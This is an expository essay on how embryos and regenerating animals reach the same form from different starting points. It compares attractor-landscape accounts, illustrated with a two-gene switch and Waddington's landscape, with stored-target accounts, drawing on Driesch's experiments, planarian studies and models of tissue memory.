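# Attractor landscapes and stored targets as explanations of how bodies reach the same form from different starting points

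## The same anatomy from different starting points

Equifinality means reaching the same end state from different starting states or by different routes. Some of the best-known examples come from animal development and regeneration. An early embryo that loses half its cells may still grow into a complete but smaller animal, and some adult animals regrow a lost limb, or most of the body, and stop growing once they regain their usual shape. Biologists have known this for well over a century and still disagree about how to explain it. One explanation is that interactions among cells and tissues lead from many different starting points to the same form. Another is that the tissue contains some record of the correct anatomy, and growth continues until the body matches it.

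The argument goes back to an experiment that the German embryologist Hans Driesch began in the spring of 1891. Three years earlier Wilhelm Roux had killed one of the two cells of a newly divided frog egg with a hot needle, and the surviving cell had grown into half an embryo. Roux concluded that the cells' fates were already fixed at the two-cell stage, and that an embryo is therefore a mosaic of independent parts. Driesch agreed and meant to confirm the result in sea urchins.

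Kearl, in *The Potency of the First Two Cleavage Cells in Echinoderm Development*, describes how Driesch put about a hundred two-cell embryos into a small glass vessel with a little sea water and shook it hard for about five minutes. Each batch yielded only about ten separated cells. Driesch eventually had about fifty, of which thirty survived the first few divisions.

At first the isolated cells behaved as Roux would have predicted, each dividing as though its partner were still attached. At the stage when a normal embryo has sixteen cells, each had produced eight, arranged exactly like half an embryo. On the first evening the rim of this half-ball began to curl inward, and by the next morning a small but complete hollow sphere was swimming in the dish. A whole gut formed inside it, though Driesch had still expected half of one, and the embryo then became a whole pluteus, the free-swimming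 larva of the sea urchin, normal in everything except size. In 1910 Jesse McClendon separated frog cells instead of killing one, as Roux had, and got the same result as Driesch, so Roux's half-embryo apparently owed its shape to the dead cell left in place.

Driesch also pressed eggs between glass plates, so that the first eight cells lay in one flat sheet instead of two rings of four. Every nucleus now had different neighbours from usual, but the eggs still developed into normal larvae.

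Driesch did not declare until 1899 that no machine could produce the same anatomy from different starting points. Churchill's *From Machine-Theory to Entelechy* traces how he changed his mind. In 1894 Driesch still held what he later called a machine theory of life, in which every nucleus kept the full hereditary material, the surrounding cell substance filtered the stimuli that reached it, and each chemical reaction triggered the next. In Naples, in the winter of 1894–95, he cut older embryos in two after the gut had formed. Both halves healed and became small larvae, and each gut had the usual three sections in their usual proportions. The machine theory could explain the two constrictions in a normal gut by supposing that a stimulus travelled in from each end and took effect wherever the tissue was ready for it. In a gut of arbitrary length, however, the stimuli would have to weaken and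 the receptive places would have to move by just the right amounts, and Driesch could not see how an arbitrary cut would bring that about.

Driesch defined a machine as a specific arrangement of physical and chemical parts that works to produce a specific result. He reasoned that if a machine builds the animal, any piece of an embryo that can develop into a whole animal must contain the complete machine. The same is true of a piece cut slightly to one side, or a slightly larger one, and all these pieces overlap. Every bit of tissue would then have to be every part of the machine at once, which Driesch thought absurd. He therefore adopted vitalism, the view that physics and chemistry cannot account for life, and called the missing factor *entelechy*, a word he took from Aristotle.

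This argument is better than its conclusion suggests. It rules out a single blueprint spread across the embryo with each region holding its own portion. But every cell could still carry the same instructions and act on them according to signals from its neighbours, and any large enough piece of such an embryo would have everything it needs. Driesch's own theory of 1894 was already close to that. Proportion was the main difficulty, and biologists now have at least part of an answer. *Embryonic scaling* (Timoshina and Zaraisky, 2026) reviews genes whose activity changes with the size of the embryo. In sea urchins, two of these genes produce the enzymes Span and Bp10, which adjust the chemical gradients that lay out the body so that the pattern shrinks along with the embryo. The review also cites a mathematical result that, in a sealed system of reacting and diffusing chemicals, a pattern cannot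 keep its proportions unless at least one component varies with the system's size. Driesch had in effect seen the need for such a component and concluded that chemistry could not supply it.

### What counts as equifinality

The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy, in *General System Theory* (1968), answered Driesch on more general grounds. In a closed system, one isolated from its surroundings, the final state depends on the initial one. If chemicals react in a sealed vessel, for example, their final concentrations depend on how much of each went in. Living things are open systems: they take in matter and release it. An open system can reach the same final state "from different initial conditions and in different ways", which von Bertalanffy called equifinality.

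Suppose a substance enters a cell at a constant rate *a*, and a fixed fraction *k* of whatever is present breaks down each minute. The amount *x* changes at the rate *a* − *kx*. It rises when *x* is below *a*/*k* and falls when *x* is above, so it settles at *a*/*k* whatever the starting amount. Von Bertalanffy's own example was the growth of rats. A vitamin deficiency stopped their growth at the fiftieth day, but they still reached the normal final weight after returning to a normal diet.

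Von Bertalanffy went on to claim that any open system that attains a steady state must be equifinal, which is too strong. Some open systems are bistable, meaning that they have two stable states, and their history determines which one they occupy. One quantity settling at *a*/*k* is also much simpler than an egg developing into a larva with a skeleton and a gut. Von Bertalanffy conceded that nobody could specify the processes that lead from an egg to an animal. He offered only what the economist Friedrich Hayek had called "explanation in principle", which was enough to remove the supposed conflict with physics.

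Equifinality means reaching the same end from different starting points, whereas reliability means consistently reaching the same end from the same start. A pottery that turns identical lumps of clay into identical cups is reliable. It would be equifinal if half a lump, or a lump already squashed flat, still came out as a whole cup. A process can have one property with little of the other. *Optimized protocols for generating half-sized embryos from separated first two blastomeres* reports that between 60 and 90 per cent of separated sea urchin cells, depending on the batch of eggs, developed at least as far as the stage at which the gut forms. Many failed, but those that succeeded had started with half the usual material.

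Suzuki, Yaguchi and colleagues (2025) repeated Driesch's experiment with a Japanese species in *Unraveling the regulative development and molecular mechanisms of identical sea urchin twins* and found that halved embryos develop by an unusual route. A whole embryo goes on dividing after the sixteen-cell stage until it forms a hollow ball. A halved embryo spreads into a flat sheet one cell thick, the edges lift to make a cup, and the cup closes into a sphere. As it closes, the future front and rear of the body come into contact, so genes normally active at opposite poles are active almost side by side. Six hours later, these genes are again active at opposite poles.

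To find out which end had moved, the team dyed cells at the original front pole. In 79 per cent of the halves, those cells ended up in the side of the body, so the front had formed somewhere new. This change depended on Wnt/β-catenin signalling, which also helps to set the front-to-rear axis in undisturbed embryos. When the researchers blocked it, the dyed cells stayed at the front. The correction therefore seems to reuse the processes of normal development. This is only weak evidence that the embryo needs no separate guide to its final form, because a tissue with a stored record of the correct layout would also need signals to act on that record.

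Embryos can recover from only some disruptions. Timoshina and Zaraisky note that the upper and lower tiers of an eight-cell sea urchin embryo, once separated, do not develop into two small whole embryos. Earlier embryologists had cut unfertilized eggs across the equator and fertilized both halves. According to *Nuclearization of β-catenin in ectodermal precursors confers organizer-like ability to induce endomesoderm*, the lower halves developed almost normally and the upper halves became hollow balls of outer tissue with no gut. Driesch's cells did better because the first division runs from top to bottom, giving each cell part of both regions.

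Animals other than sea urchins also show equifinality. Biologists believe that identical human twins arise when a single embryo splits, which can happen at several stages, according to *Cellular mechanisms of monozygotic twinning* (Jin, Han and Zenker, 2024). Planarians, a group of flatworms, can regrow from a piece of an adult. *Does Evolution Have a Target Morphology?* (Fields and Levin, 2020) gives the example of a fragment cut from *Dugesia japonica* regrowing into a complete worm.

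### Signals, stem cells and voltage

The cells of an embryo mostly carry the same genes, so something else must make a cell in the head region behave differently from one in the tail. Biologists use the term "positional information" for molecular signals that vary from place to place and so mark where a cell lies. In Lewis Wolpert's classic model, the concentration of a substance falls gradually across a tissue, and cells switch on different genes depending on which thresholds the local concentration exceeds.

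Planarians grow new tissue from neoblasts, dividing stem cells that replace worn-out cells in ordinary life and supply new ones after an injury. Together, neoblasts can produce every cell type in the worm. This explains where a new head gets its cells, but not why a head grows at one wound and a tail at another.

Researchers often study what a gene does by silencing it with RNA interference. A cell builds a protein from messenger RNA, a working copy of the gene. When researchers introduce double-stranded RNA with a matching sequence, the cell's enzymes destroy the messenger RNA, and the cell makes less of the protein. The gene stays intact, so an animal can develop a very different anatomy with no change to its DNA sequence.

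Cells also keep a voltage across their outer membranes. Proteins in the membrane pump ions (charged atoms) or let them through, which usually leaves the inside of the cell negative relative to the outside. Nerve cells change this voltage quickly, and other cells change it more slowly. Pezzulo and Levin (2015), in *Re-Membering the Body*, report that mature, resting cells tend to be strongly negative, while embryonic cells, stem cells and tumour cells are closer to zero. The arrangement of these voltages across a tissue is its membrane voltage pattern. Gap junctions, channels that let ions and small molecules pass between neighbouring cells, help to shape the pattern. Cells joined by open gap junctions can settle at a common voltage, and a boundary can persist between groups where the junctions are closed or absent.

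There is evidence that these voltages influence anatomy. Pezzulo and Levin write that the voltage pattern in a frog's developing face shows where the eyes will form, and that disturbing it shifts the boundaries of gene activity and alters the face. They also describe tadpoles that could not regrow their tails until one hour of an imposed electrical state set off complete regrowth, which took eight days. A stimulus that short and simple cannot have contained the layout of a tail, so whatever determines the layout was already in the animal. The experiment does not show what form it takes.

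### Two accounts

According to the attractor account, equifinality results from how cells and tissues interact. Each cell responds to the signals, forces and voltages around it and changes them in turn. This process has a stable end state, called an attractor, toward which nearby states move, and the normal anatomy is that end state. Nothing in the embryo describes it separately, just as nothing in the example of the substance in the cell describes the level *a*/*k*. Genes still matter a great deal because they help set the rates and thresholds on which the outcome depends. Von Bertalanffy held an early version of this view. He treated equifinality and feedback, such as that in a thermostat, as two different models of goal-directed behaviour. He classed the self-repair of embryos as equifinality and thought that feedback mechanisms took over as development went on.

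According to the stored-target account, some physical state of the tissue, distinct from its present anatomy, specifies the anatomy to be reached, and cells act on the difference between the present anatomy and the specified one. Pezzulo and Levin propose that tissues keep this record as a kind of memory, using the same ion channels and electrical connections that brains use. They point to tadpoles that become frogs with normal faces after experimenters have rearranged their facial parts, and to animals whose normal form seems open to lasting change, such as planarians that go on regrowing two heads. They call the anatomy at which growth and remodelling stop the target morphology. As they define it, the term fits either account, since a process can stop at a certain point without any record of that point. Researchers do not always separate the two accounts. In one paper, Fields and Levin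 describe the normal anatomy both as a set point, the value to which a regulated quantity returns, and as an attractor.

Equifinality cannot show whether a system stores a target, because systems with and without one can reach the same end state from different starting points. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom because of the bowl's shape, gravity and friction. No part of the bowl records where the marble should end up or measures how far it has to go. A thermostat that controls both heating and cooling will bring a room to 20 degrees whether the room starts cold or hot. It does store a target, the setting on the dial, and it has a comparator, a mechanism whose output depends on the difference between that setting and the measured temperature.

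On a graph of position or temperature against time, a marble in a bowl and a room with a thermostat-controlled heater look much alike. Both reach the same end state from many starting points and return to it after a small disturbance. Both also fail if the disturbance is large enough, as when a hard throw sends the marble over the rim or a severe frost cools the room more than the heater can offset. More cases of equifinality would therefore not help distinguish an attractor landscape from a stored target. If embryologists found another hundred ways to cut up a sea urchin embryo and still get a normal larva, the result would fit a wide bowl and a powerful heater equally well.

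The two accounts overlap, because a system with a stored target also has an attractor. The room, heater and thermostat together settle into a stable state. The stored-target account adds that something in the tissue corresponds to the thermostat's dial. An experimenter could in principle turn that dial without altering the present anatomy, and the body would then grow toward a different form. A marble in a bowl has no such component, so moving its resting place requires tilting or reshaping the bowl. In living tissue, it is much less obvious whether an experimenter has changed a stored target or reshaped the landscape.

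## Attractors and Waddington's landscape

The best-known picture of development as a landscape comes from the British embryologist Conrad Waddington, who worked on it in the 1940s and published its most famous version in *The Strategy of the Genes* (1957). A ball, representing a cell, rolls down a hillside through a valley that forks repeatedly. Each fork is a point where the cell's development can go either way. The ball ends up on one of several valley floors at the foot of the hill, each representing a mature cell type such as nerve or muscle.

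Waddington used the word "canalization" for the tendency of development to return to its usual course after a disturbance. *Towards a mathematical framework for modelling cell fate dynamics* explains that the steep valley sides in his drawing represent this tendency. A ball knocked partway up a steep side rolls back and continues along the same valley. Near a fork, where the ridge between two valleys is still low, the same knock might send the ball into the wrong valley.

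A second drawing in the 1957 book shows the hillside from underneath, as a sheet that a network of guy-ropes pulls into shape. Briscoe Lab's *The Dynamics of Cell Fate Specification In The Single Cell Era* identifies the ropes with interactions among genes. *Theory of cell fate* quotes another passage, in which Waddington likened the genes to "the geological structure which moulds the form of the valley". Many ropes hold each stretch of ground in place, so no single rope corresponds to a valley or to the cell type at the end of it, and slackening one rope may shift several valleys at once.

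Waddington drew a landscape with one starting point and many possible ends, which is almost the reverse of equifinality. A system with only two variables shows how the same kind of landscape can lead many starting points to one end.

### A switch made from two genes

Take a cell with two proteins, each of which blocks production of the other. Biologists often find this arrangement where one kind of cell gives rise to two. *Mapping Transcriptomic Vector Fields of Single Cells* gives the example of PU.1 and GATA1, a pair that acts in the formation of blood cells, although each of those proteins also promotes its own production. In the simplest version, the amounts *x* and *y* change as follows:

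*dx/dt* = *a*/(1 + *y*²) − *x*

*dy/dt* = *a*/(1 + *x*²) − *y*

The number *a* is the fastest rate at which the cell can make either protein. The more *y* there is, the more slowly the cell makes *x*, and vice versa. The last term in each line is the rate at which the protein breaks down, with time measured in average protein lifetimes. The state of this cell is the pair (*x*, *y*), and its state space is the plane containing every possible pair. The state space of a real cell would need thousands of axes, one for each quantity that affects what happens next.

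The cell is at rest when both rates are zero, which requires *x*(1 + *y*²) = *a* and *y*(1 + *x*²) = *a*. Subtracting one equation from the other gives (*x* − *y*)(1 − *xy*) = 0, so either the two amounts are equal or their product is 1. If the product is 1, both equations become *x* + *y* = *a*. For *a* = 3, the solutions are then (2.618, 0.382) and (0.382, 2.618). If the amounts are equal, *x* + *x*³ = 3, so both are about 1.21.

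The two lopsided states are attractors. The balanced state is a saddle, a resting point that attracts along some directions and repels along others, like the top of a mountain pass. Near it, a disturbance that raises both proteins equally dies away quickly, but any difference between them grows by about 19 per cent per unit of time.

The diagonal *x* = *y* divides the plane into two basins of attraction. Every cell that starts with more *x* than *y* ends at (2.618, 0.382), whether it starts almost empty at (0.1, 0), overfull at (5, 4) or nearly balanced at (1.3, 1.2). Two short equations are enough to produce this equifinality. They do not contain the number 2.618, and nothing in the cell compares the current amount of *x* with it.

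A brief signal can permanently change a cell's state. Suppose the cell rests at (2.618, 0.382) and an outside signal makes it produce extra *y* at a rate of 3. After 0.5 units of time, the state is about (2.16, 1.58). If the signal stops then, *x* is still larger than *y* and the cell returns to its original state. If the signal continues, the two amounts become equal after about 0.7 units. A signal lasting one unit therefore leaves *y* larger, and the cell moves to (0.382, 2.618) and stays there, even though the equations, including *a*, have not changed. So a permanent change after a brief signal does not by itself show that the signal rewrote a stored target.

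Changing *a* can alter the number of attractors. Two positive numbers whose product is 1 cannot add up to less than 2, so the lopsided states no longer exist below *a* = 2. Only the balanced state remains, and it is now stable. At *a* = 1.5, both proteins settle near 0.86 regardless of the cell's history. A qualitative change like this, caused by a smooth change in a parameter, is called a bifurcation.

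In this example, both attractors merge with the saddle at the same moment, but only because the two genes are exactly alike. Raju and Siggia (2023), in *A geometrical perspective on development*, point out that such a merger depends on a special symmetry and biologists would need a strong reason to expect it in a real cell. If one gene is slightly stronger than the other, the saddle merges with only one attractor and the two disappear, which is how a cell state usually vanishes. The other attractor remains intact.

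### When the landscape is exact

A ball rolling straight downhill moves in the direction of the steepest slope. For the switch to behave exactly this way, a small change in *y* would have to affect the rate of *x* as strongly as a small change in *x* affects the rate of *y*. At (2.618, 0.382), the two effects differ by a factor of almost seven, so no height function's slope can by itself give the motion of even this simple system.

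There is, however, a height that always falls as the switch moves:

*V* = *a*²/((1 + *x*²)(1 + *y*²)) + *a*(arctan *x* + arctan *y*) − *ax*/(1 + *x*²) − *ay*/(1 + *y*²)

For *a* = 3, *V* is 3.71 at both attractors and 3.82 at the saddle, so the pass between the basins is only about 0.1 above their floors. Recovering the motion from *V* requires dividing its slope in the *x* direction by 2*ax*/(1 + *x*²)², and its slope in the *y* direction by the matching expression in *y*. A rule of this kind, which mathematicians call a metric, determines how the slope at each point translates into speed and direction.

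The switch is one case of a general result. Raju and Siggia cite a theorem by the mathematician Stephen Smale about systems that have a limited number of resting points, keep their qualitative behaviour when the equations change slightly, and do not cycle endlessly. Every such system has a potential, a height function of this kind, which together with a metric determines its flow. Rand, Raju and colleagues applied this mathematics to gene networks in *Geometry of gene regulatory dynamics* (2021) and classified the landscapes that can arise when a cell has three possible fates.

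The metric can matter as much as the height. Sáez, Briscoe and Rand (2022), in *Dynamical landscapes of cell fate decisions*, drew the same hills and valleys with two different metrics. The resting points stayed in place, but a path down from one of the passes ended in a different valley. A drawing like Waddington's therefore leaves out information that may decide where a cell ends up.

Some systems have no such landscape. A biological clock that keeps running repeatedly returns to the same state, which a ball rolling downhill cannot do. Even where a potential exists, researchers often estimate it by treating the states where cells are most often found as the lowest points. *Noise Distorts the Epigenetic Landscape and Shapes Cell-Fate Decisions* examines how random fluctuations can distort these estimates. Biologists may therefore use "landscape" to mean an exact potential with its metric,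 an estimate from noisy data, or only a visual metaphor.

### Landscapes fitted to living cells

For decades the picture yielded few testable predictions. Sáez, Blassberg and colleagues (2022), in *Statistically derived geometrical landscapes capture principles of decision-making dynamics*, fitted a landscape to mouse embryonic stem cells grown in a dish. They switched two signals, WNT and FGF, on and off at different times and measured five proteins in individual cells. The measurements fell into clusters, which the researchers treated as attractors. Cells began in an early state called epiblast. They could then become nervous tissue typical of the front of the body, or enter an intermediate state, caudal epiblast, which leads to either spinal cord or mesoderm, the tissue that later forms muscle and bone.

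The model represented each cell as a ball on a two-dimensional surface. Random jolts moved the ball, and signals reshaped the surface. The team fitted the model's 20 adjustable parameters to 343 measurements of the share of cells in each state and held back another 196 as a check.

The two forks turned out to differ. Epiblast has two exits, and a signal removes the barrier to one of them, so all the cells leave in the same direction. Caudal epiblast has a single exit, and the WNT signal determines whether the path beyond it leads to spinal cord or mesoderm. When the path is close to switching, small random differences between cells split the population between the two fates. An embryo can therefore make both tissues from one pool of cells and adjust their proportions.

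In simulations with the fitted model, cells that had begun to leave the epiblast state returned to it if the WNT signal stopped after 12 hours. Many real cells did the same. This was a fairly demanding test of the model because the data used to fit it included no returning cells.

The model then failed a harder test. The researchers turned on WNT for 12 hours, interrupted it twice for three hours at a time, and then left it on. In the simulations, about half the cells became front-type nervous tissue, and almost none were left in caudal epiblast on the fifth day. In the dish, few cells became front-type nervous tissue, and many remained in caudal epiblast. Sáez and colleagues added these results to the fitting data, which made the caudal epiblast attractor more stable. The revised landscape implied that cells already in the front-type nervous state would stay there even under strong WNT and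 FGF signals. A new experiment, whose results were not used in the fitting, confirmed this.

More recent work comes closer to equifinality. In *Dynamic Landscape Analysis of cell fate decisions provides predictive models*, Fontaine, Delás and colleagues (2026) studied cells of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. They used a drug to activate the Sonic hedgehog signal at different strengths, and found that cells could become one type, p3, by either a direct route or a slower one that passes through states on the way to motor neurons. Their model implied that withholding the drug for the first 24 hours would send nearly all the eventual p3 cells along the slower route. When the team tried this, p3 cells still appeared by the seventh day, even though the usual intermediate state on the direct route was almost absent.

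Another prediction by Fontaine and colleagues failed when they gave cells a strong signal for 24 hours and then removed it. The population developed as though the signal were still present, and almost no cells stayed in an early state. The researchers had expected many to be trapped there because they assumed that the landscape would immediately return to its no-signal shape. Instead, the landscape that best fitted the cells after withdrawal was nearly identical to the one for a constant signal.

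In the two-gene switch, a brief signal moved the cell into another basin, and the landscape then returned to its old shape. Here the landscape seemed to keep its new shape, so something outside the two-dimensional model must have preserved the signal's effect. If researchers identified that missing factor and added it to the state space as another axis, the same event would look like a ball crossing into another basin of a larger, unchanged landscape. So whether an intervention has moved the ball or reshaped the landscape depends partly on which quantities the model includes.

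Other groups have tied landscapes more closely to gene activity. In *Reconstructing Waddington's Landscape from Data*, Cislo, Delás and colleagues fitted landscapes directly to measurements of many genes and also found that brief signals had irreversible effects in neural tube cells. In *Finding signatures of low-dimensional geometric landscapes in high-dimensional cell fate transitions*, Yampolskaya, Ikonomou and Mehta (2025) used a model based on Hopfield networks, in which stored patterns act as attractors, and found signs of a few standard kinds of fork in mouse lung and blood cells.

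A fitted landscape summarizes how cells behave but does not explain why its valleys are where they are. In *Sandscapes*, Boukacem, Mani and Francois (2026) regard the origin of that structure as an open problem. In their model, cells reshape the landscape as they move. Each mature cell type attracts cells, but its pull weakens as more cells adopt it. Given only the mature types of blood cell, the model produced a realistic branching tree that included known intermediate stages. This may help explain the branching, but it does not explain the mature types, which the researchers supplied at the start.

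### From cell types to anatomy

A hand and a foot contain much the same cell types in different arrangements, so a landscape of cell types cannot by itself explain anatomy. The state space has to cover the whole tissue. If a tissue has 1,000 cells and each contains the two-protein switch, its state space has 2,000 axes, not counting those for the position or shape of each cell. A complete pattern, with some cells high in *x* and others high in *y*, is a single point in that space. For the attractor account to work, the normal anatomy must be one such point or a small group of them, with a basin wide enough to include the embryos and fragments that recover.

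In the stem cell experiments the researchers supplied the signals, but in an embryo many of them come from neighbouring cells. *Environmental and cell-cell signaling shape developmental trajectories across morphogenetic landscapes* (2026) models a row of cells, each with two possible fates, in a chemical gradient. In the model, without signals between neighbours, a cell had to be very close to a tipping point to develop reliably, and development took longer.

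In one row of cells in the roundworm *C. elegans*, five cells can each adopt one of three fates, two of which build the vulva, the opening through which the worm lays eggs. A nearby anchor cell sends them one signal, and they send each other a second. When researchers destroyed the anchor cell while the cells were still adopting their fates, they found equal numbers of the two vulval fates. Raju and Siggia explain that this ruled out a landscape with the three fates in a line, because the proportions would then have depended on when the anchor cell was destroyed. Timed damage can therefore distinguish between landscapes even when the cells interact.

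A tissue can also form a pattern when no cell starts in a special position. Alan Turing described a mechanism for this in 1952, and Alfred Gierer and Hans Meinhardt developed it further in 1972. In their version, an activator promotes production of both itself and an inhibitor, which spreads faster. The two are in balance in a uniform tissue, but the balance is unstable because a spot with slightly more activator produces still more. The inhibitor made there spreads outward and prevents other peaks from forming nearby. The tissue settles into a stable arrangement of regions with high and low activator levels, which is an attractor of the whole tissue.

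Such a pattern can grow back. Cutting off the peak also removes the main source of inhibitor. The inhibitor left in the fragment breaks down, activator accumulates again, and a new peak forms.

This mechanism does not easily adjust to body size. A substance that spreads at rate *D* and breaks down at rate *k* typically travels about √(*D*/*k*). If *D* is one square micrometre per second and the substance's lifetime (1/*k*) is 10,000 seconds, that distance is 100 micrometres, whether the animal is one millimetre long or ten. A small fragment would have room for only part of the normal pattern, and a long animal might form extra peaks. Doubling the distance by slowing breakdown would require reducing *k* to a quarter of its value.

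In 2015 Steffen Werner and colleagues proposed a self-adjusting version of Turing's mechanism. It includes a third diffusing substance, called an expander, which takes part in a feedback loop that alters the reaction rates of the other substances until the pattern's length matches the tissue's. Driesch thought chemistry could not supply this kind of size-dependent component. The expander carries information about the fragment's current size but specifies no size or shape to be reached, so the model restores proportions without a stored target.

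Planarians seem to have something like this at both ends of the body. In *Antagonistic Self-Organizing Patterning Systems Control Maintenance and Regeneration of the Anteroposterior Axis*, Stückemann, Cleland and colleagues (2017) cut worms into ten slices and measured β-catenin, a protein that accumulates where Wnt signalling is strong. The tip of the tail had about four times as much as the head. Wnt signalling also switched on several of the genes that produce Wnt signals, so the gradient helps maintain itself.

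The researchers tested whether the tail gradient depends on the head by silencing the gene *ptc*, which produced worms with a tail at each end. These worms had β-catenin peaks at both tips and a low point in the middle, so a tail can evidently form its gradient without a head.

The head also has its own patterning system. Silencing β-catenin, which weakens the Wnt signal, produced small extra heads along the edges of the body, each with its own midline and its head genes in roughly the normal order. If a weak Wnt signal were all it took to make a head, the whole worm should have become uniform head tissue. By contrast, silencing *APC*, a gene that normally keeps β-catenin low, activated tail genes everywhere and erased the head-to-tail pattern.

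From these results, Stückemann and colleagues proposed that the head and tail each organize themselves and inhibit each other. This arrangement is the same as the two-gene switch, but on the scale of a body. In an intact worm, the balance between the two systems sets the proportions of head and tail. At a wound, one system takes over. For about 12 hours after a cut, β-catenin levels rose and fell similarly at future heads and future tails, but by 16 hours they were diverging. After two weeks, the gradients in the regenerated worms matched those of uncut worms, although the regenerated worms were much smaller.

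This is good evidence that much of the head-to-tail pattern organizes itself, but weaker evidence for a pure Turing system. The researchers found a plausible activator in the Wnt loop and a plausible inhibitor, the protein Notum, but did not show that the two interact as Turing's theory requires. They also thought a fully self-contained mechanism unlikely. *wnt1*, a gene that worms need to regrow a tail, lies outside the loop, and *notum* becomes strongly active only at wounds that face the missing head, so the tissue next to a cut must already differ in some way depending on the direction it faces. The molecules behind the head's own pattern were still unknown.

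Head and tail are also only positions along a line. Stückemann and colleagues suggest that combinations of the two signals could place other organs between head and tail, but a signal that marks the pharynx's position does not determine its shape. To explain shape, a model must also include cells that divide, move and push on one another, which changes the space through which the signals spread. Growth must then stop at the right form without anything specifying that form.

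The model would also have to predict the failures correctly. On the attractor account, the isolated upper tier of an eight-cell sea urchin embryo must lie outside the basin that leads to a normal larva, since it never becomes one. Researchers could test this by fitting a model to undisturbed embryos and then using it without further adjustment to predict which pieces will recover.

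## What it would mean for a tissue to store a target

If something in the tissue specifies the finished form, it could also explain why growth stops there. But it is hard to say what kind of thing could specify a form. The term "target morphology" doesn't help much, because it covers any anatomy at which growth stops, whether or not anything records it. Fields and Levin apply it even to the folded shape of a protein, which depends on the order of the protein's amino acids and on nearby helper molecules. Few biologists would expect a protein to contain a separate description of its folded shape.

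Pezzulo and Levin go further than the term requires and propose that cells consult "a true memory of shape" and correct the body to match it. They compare this to a loop that psychologists call test-operate-test-exit. A carpenter driving in a nail checks whether its head is level with the wood, hits it if not, checks again, and stops once it is level. In a tadpole with a rearranged face, the loop would need a record of the correct frog face, and cells would move in whatever way brought the present face closer to it. A fixed list of movements would not work, because the movements that turn a normal tadpole's face into a frog's would turn a scrambled face into something else.

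### Five claims in one

The proposal combines five claims. The tissue has a store, a physical state that persists while the anatomy changes. The store's content specifies an anatomy. A read-out mechanism lets the store affect what cells do. A comparator responds to the difference between the specified anatomy and the present one. A stopping condition ends growth once that difference is small enough. Each claim can hold where others fail, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for all five.

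The two-gene switch, for example, stores very little, because it can only record which of two things happened. Cells at a wound could use it to hold "head" or "tail", but the layout of a head would still have to come from somewhere else, much as a jukebox button selects a song without containing its notes. Pezzulo and Levin similarly describe the one-hour treatment that restarted tail growth in tadpoles as a signal to "build whatever normally goes here".

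A tissue can also contain detailed information that nothing uses. The rings of a tree record wet and dry years, but the tree does not use them to regulate its growth. A voltage pattern that matches a future face is therefore only a candidate for a stored target. In the frog, disturbing the pattern alters the face, which shows that something responds to it.

A player piano stores a tune in detail on a paper roll and has a mechanism that reads it, but nothing in the piano detects the sound it makes. If a string breaks, the roll keeps turning and the note is missing. Some embryonic patterns may work like this. Lobo, Solano and colleagues (2014) point out in *A linear-encoding model explains the variability of the target morphology in regeneration* that early fruit fly embryos carry stripes of protein, each corresponding to one segment of the later larva. Cells could follow such stripes once,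 with nothing to check the result. Development would then be reliable, but it would not be equifinal, meaning that it would not reach the same form from different starting points.

A tissue could also make comparisons without storing any anatomy. Suppose each cell carries a number that marks its position, and neighbours whose numbers differ by more than one divide to produce cells with the numbers in between. This tissue would correctly fill a gap in the middle of a limb. But it only compares existing parts of the body with each other. If a surgeon removed the tip of the limb, no neighbours would have numbers that differed by more than one, so nothing would grow.

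Stopping is the easiest of the five to get without the rest. The substance that enters a cell at rate *a* and breaks down at rate *kx* stops accumulating at *a*/*k* because gain then equals loss. Its equation can look misleadingly like that of a thermostat:

*dx/dt* = *a* − *kx* = *k*(*a*/*k* − *x*)

On the right, the rate of change is proportional to the difference between the present amount and a fixed value, as if the cell held a target of *a*/*k* and corrected any error. Yet no single process in the cell depends on that difference. If an experimenter adds more of the substance, the supply continues at *a*, and only the amount breaking down changes. In a room with a thermostat, by contrast, changing either the temperature or the dial setting alone changes the heater's output. To say that a tissue has a comparator is therefore to claim that it contains a component that responds to both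 the present state and the target, and a recovery curve cannot establish that such a component exists.

In *Target morphology and cell memory*, Bessonov, Levin and colleagues (2015) describe a model in which all five parts are easy to find. Each cell sends out a signal that fades with distance. It also stores one number, the total signal it received from the other cells when the body was whole. After an amputation, the surviving cells receive less signal. The shortfall drives growth, which stops when the present totals match the stored ones.

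A row of five cells shows how this works. Each cell's signal has strength 1/2 at the next cell, 1/4 at the one after, and so on, and each cell stores the total it receives from the others. The first three cells store about 0.94, 1.38 and 1.5. If the last two cells are missing, the three survivors receive only 0.75, 1 and 0.75, which is about 1.31 less in total than they stored. In the model, a new cell must join onto the wound or another new cell, and must not push any survivor above its stored total. One new cell at the cut end reduces the combined shortfall to about 0.44, and a second reduces it to zero. A third would push every survivor above its stored total, so the row stops at five. If the survivors had instead stored the totals from a row of six, the same fragment would have grown three cells.

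Bessonov and colleagues ran the equivalent test on a flat grid. They began with identical rectangles of surviving cells whose stored numbers came from different original shapes. Each rectangle grew back into the shape its numbers came from. Since the rectangles were otherwise the same, only the stored numbers could account for the different results.

In this model, every cell must exchange signals with every other cell, which limits the size of the body. In a second version, only one coordinating cell in each tissue has a memory. A body with *n* tissues needs *n*(*n* − 1) stored signal strengths and *n*² types of signal, or 20 and 25 for a body with five tissues. When Bessonov and colleagues cut the number of signal types to two, even small disturbances made the arrangement unstable. They offer both versions as possible mechanisms, so the models show that a stored target could work but not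 that any animal has one.

### How a tissue could encode a form

None of the numbers in those cells resembles a picture of the body, which raises the question of how closely the stored content must correspond to the anatomy. Lobo and colleagues distinguish three types of encoding. In a one-to-one encoding, such as a blueprint, each element of the code matches exactly one element of the result. The stripes in the fruit fly embryo are an example, and so is the activity of the gene *HyAlx* in the freshwater animal hydra, which marks where tentacles will grow. A linear encoding is more like a list of instructions, in which one symbol may stand for several neighbouring parts. Their example is a row of five white and four black pixels compressed to "5W4B". A nonlinear encoding consists of rules that apply repeatedly, so no symbol in them corresponds to a particular part of the result.

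They illustrate the difference with a branching shape. The symbol F draws one straight segment, + and − turn the pen one way or the other, and a pair of brackets encloses a side branch, after which drawing resumes from where the branch began. The nonlinear code is a single rule:

F → F[+F[−F]]

The rule replaces every F with a string containing three Fs, so one F becomes 3, then 9, then 27 segments over three rounds. Adding one short branch, [+F], to the rule turns each F into four, and three rounds then give 4, 16 and 64 segments. That one edit adds 37 segments, spread throughout the structure.

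The linear code for the original shape is the finished string of 27 F's with all its turns and brackets. Adding [+F] to this string gives 28 segments, with the new one where the edit was. Lobo and colleagues tried the insertion at every possible place in both the string and the rule. Each insertion in the string added a single branch at the matching place, while each insertion in the rule caused widespread changes to the shape.

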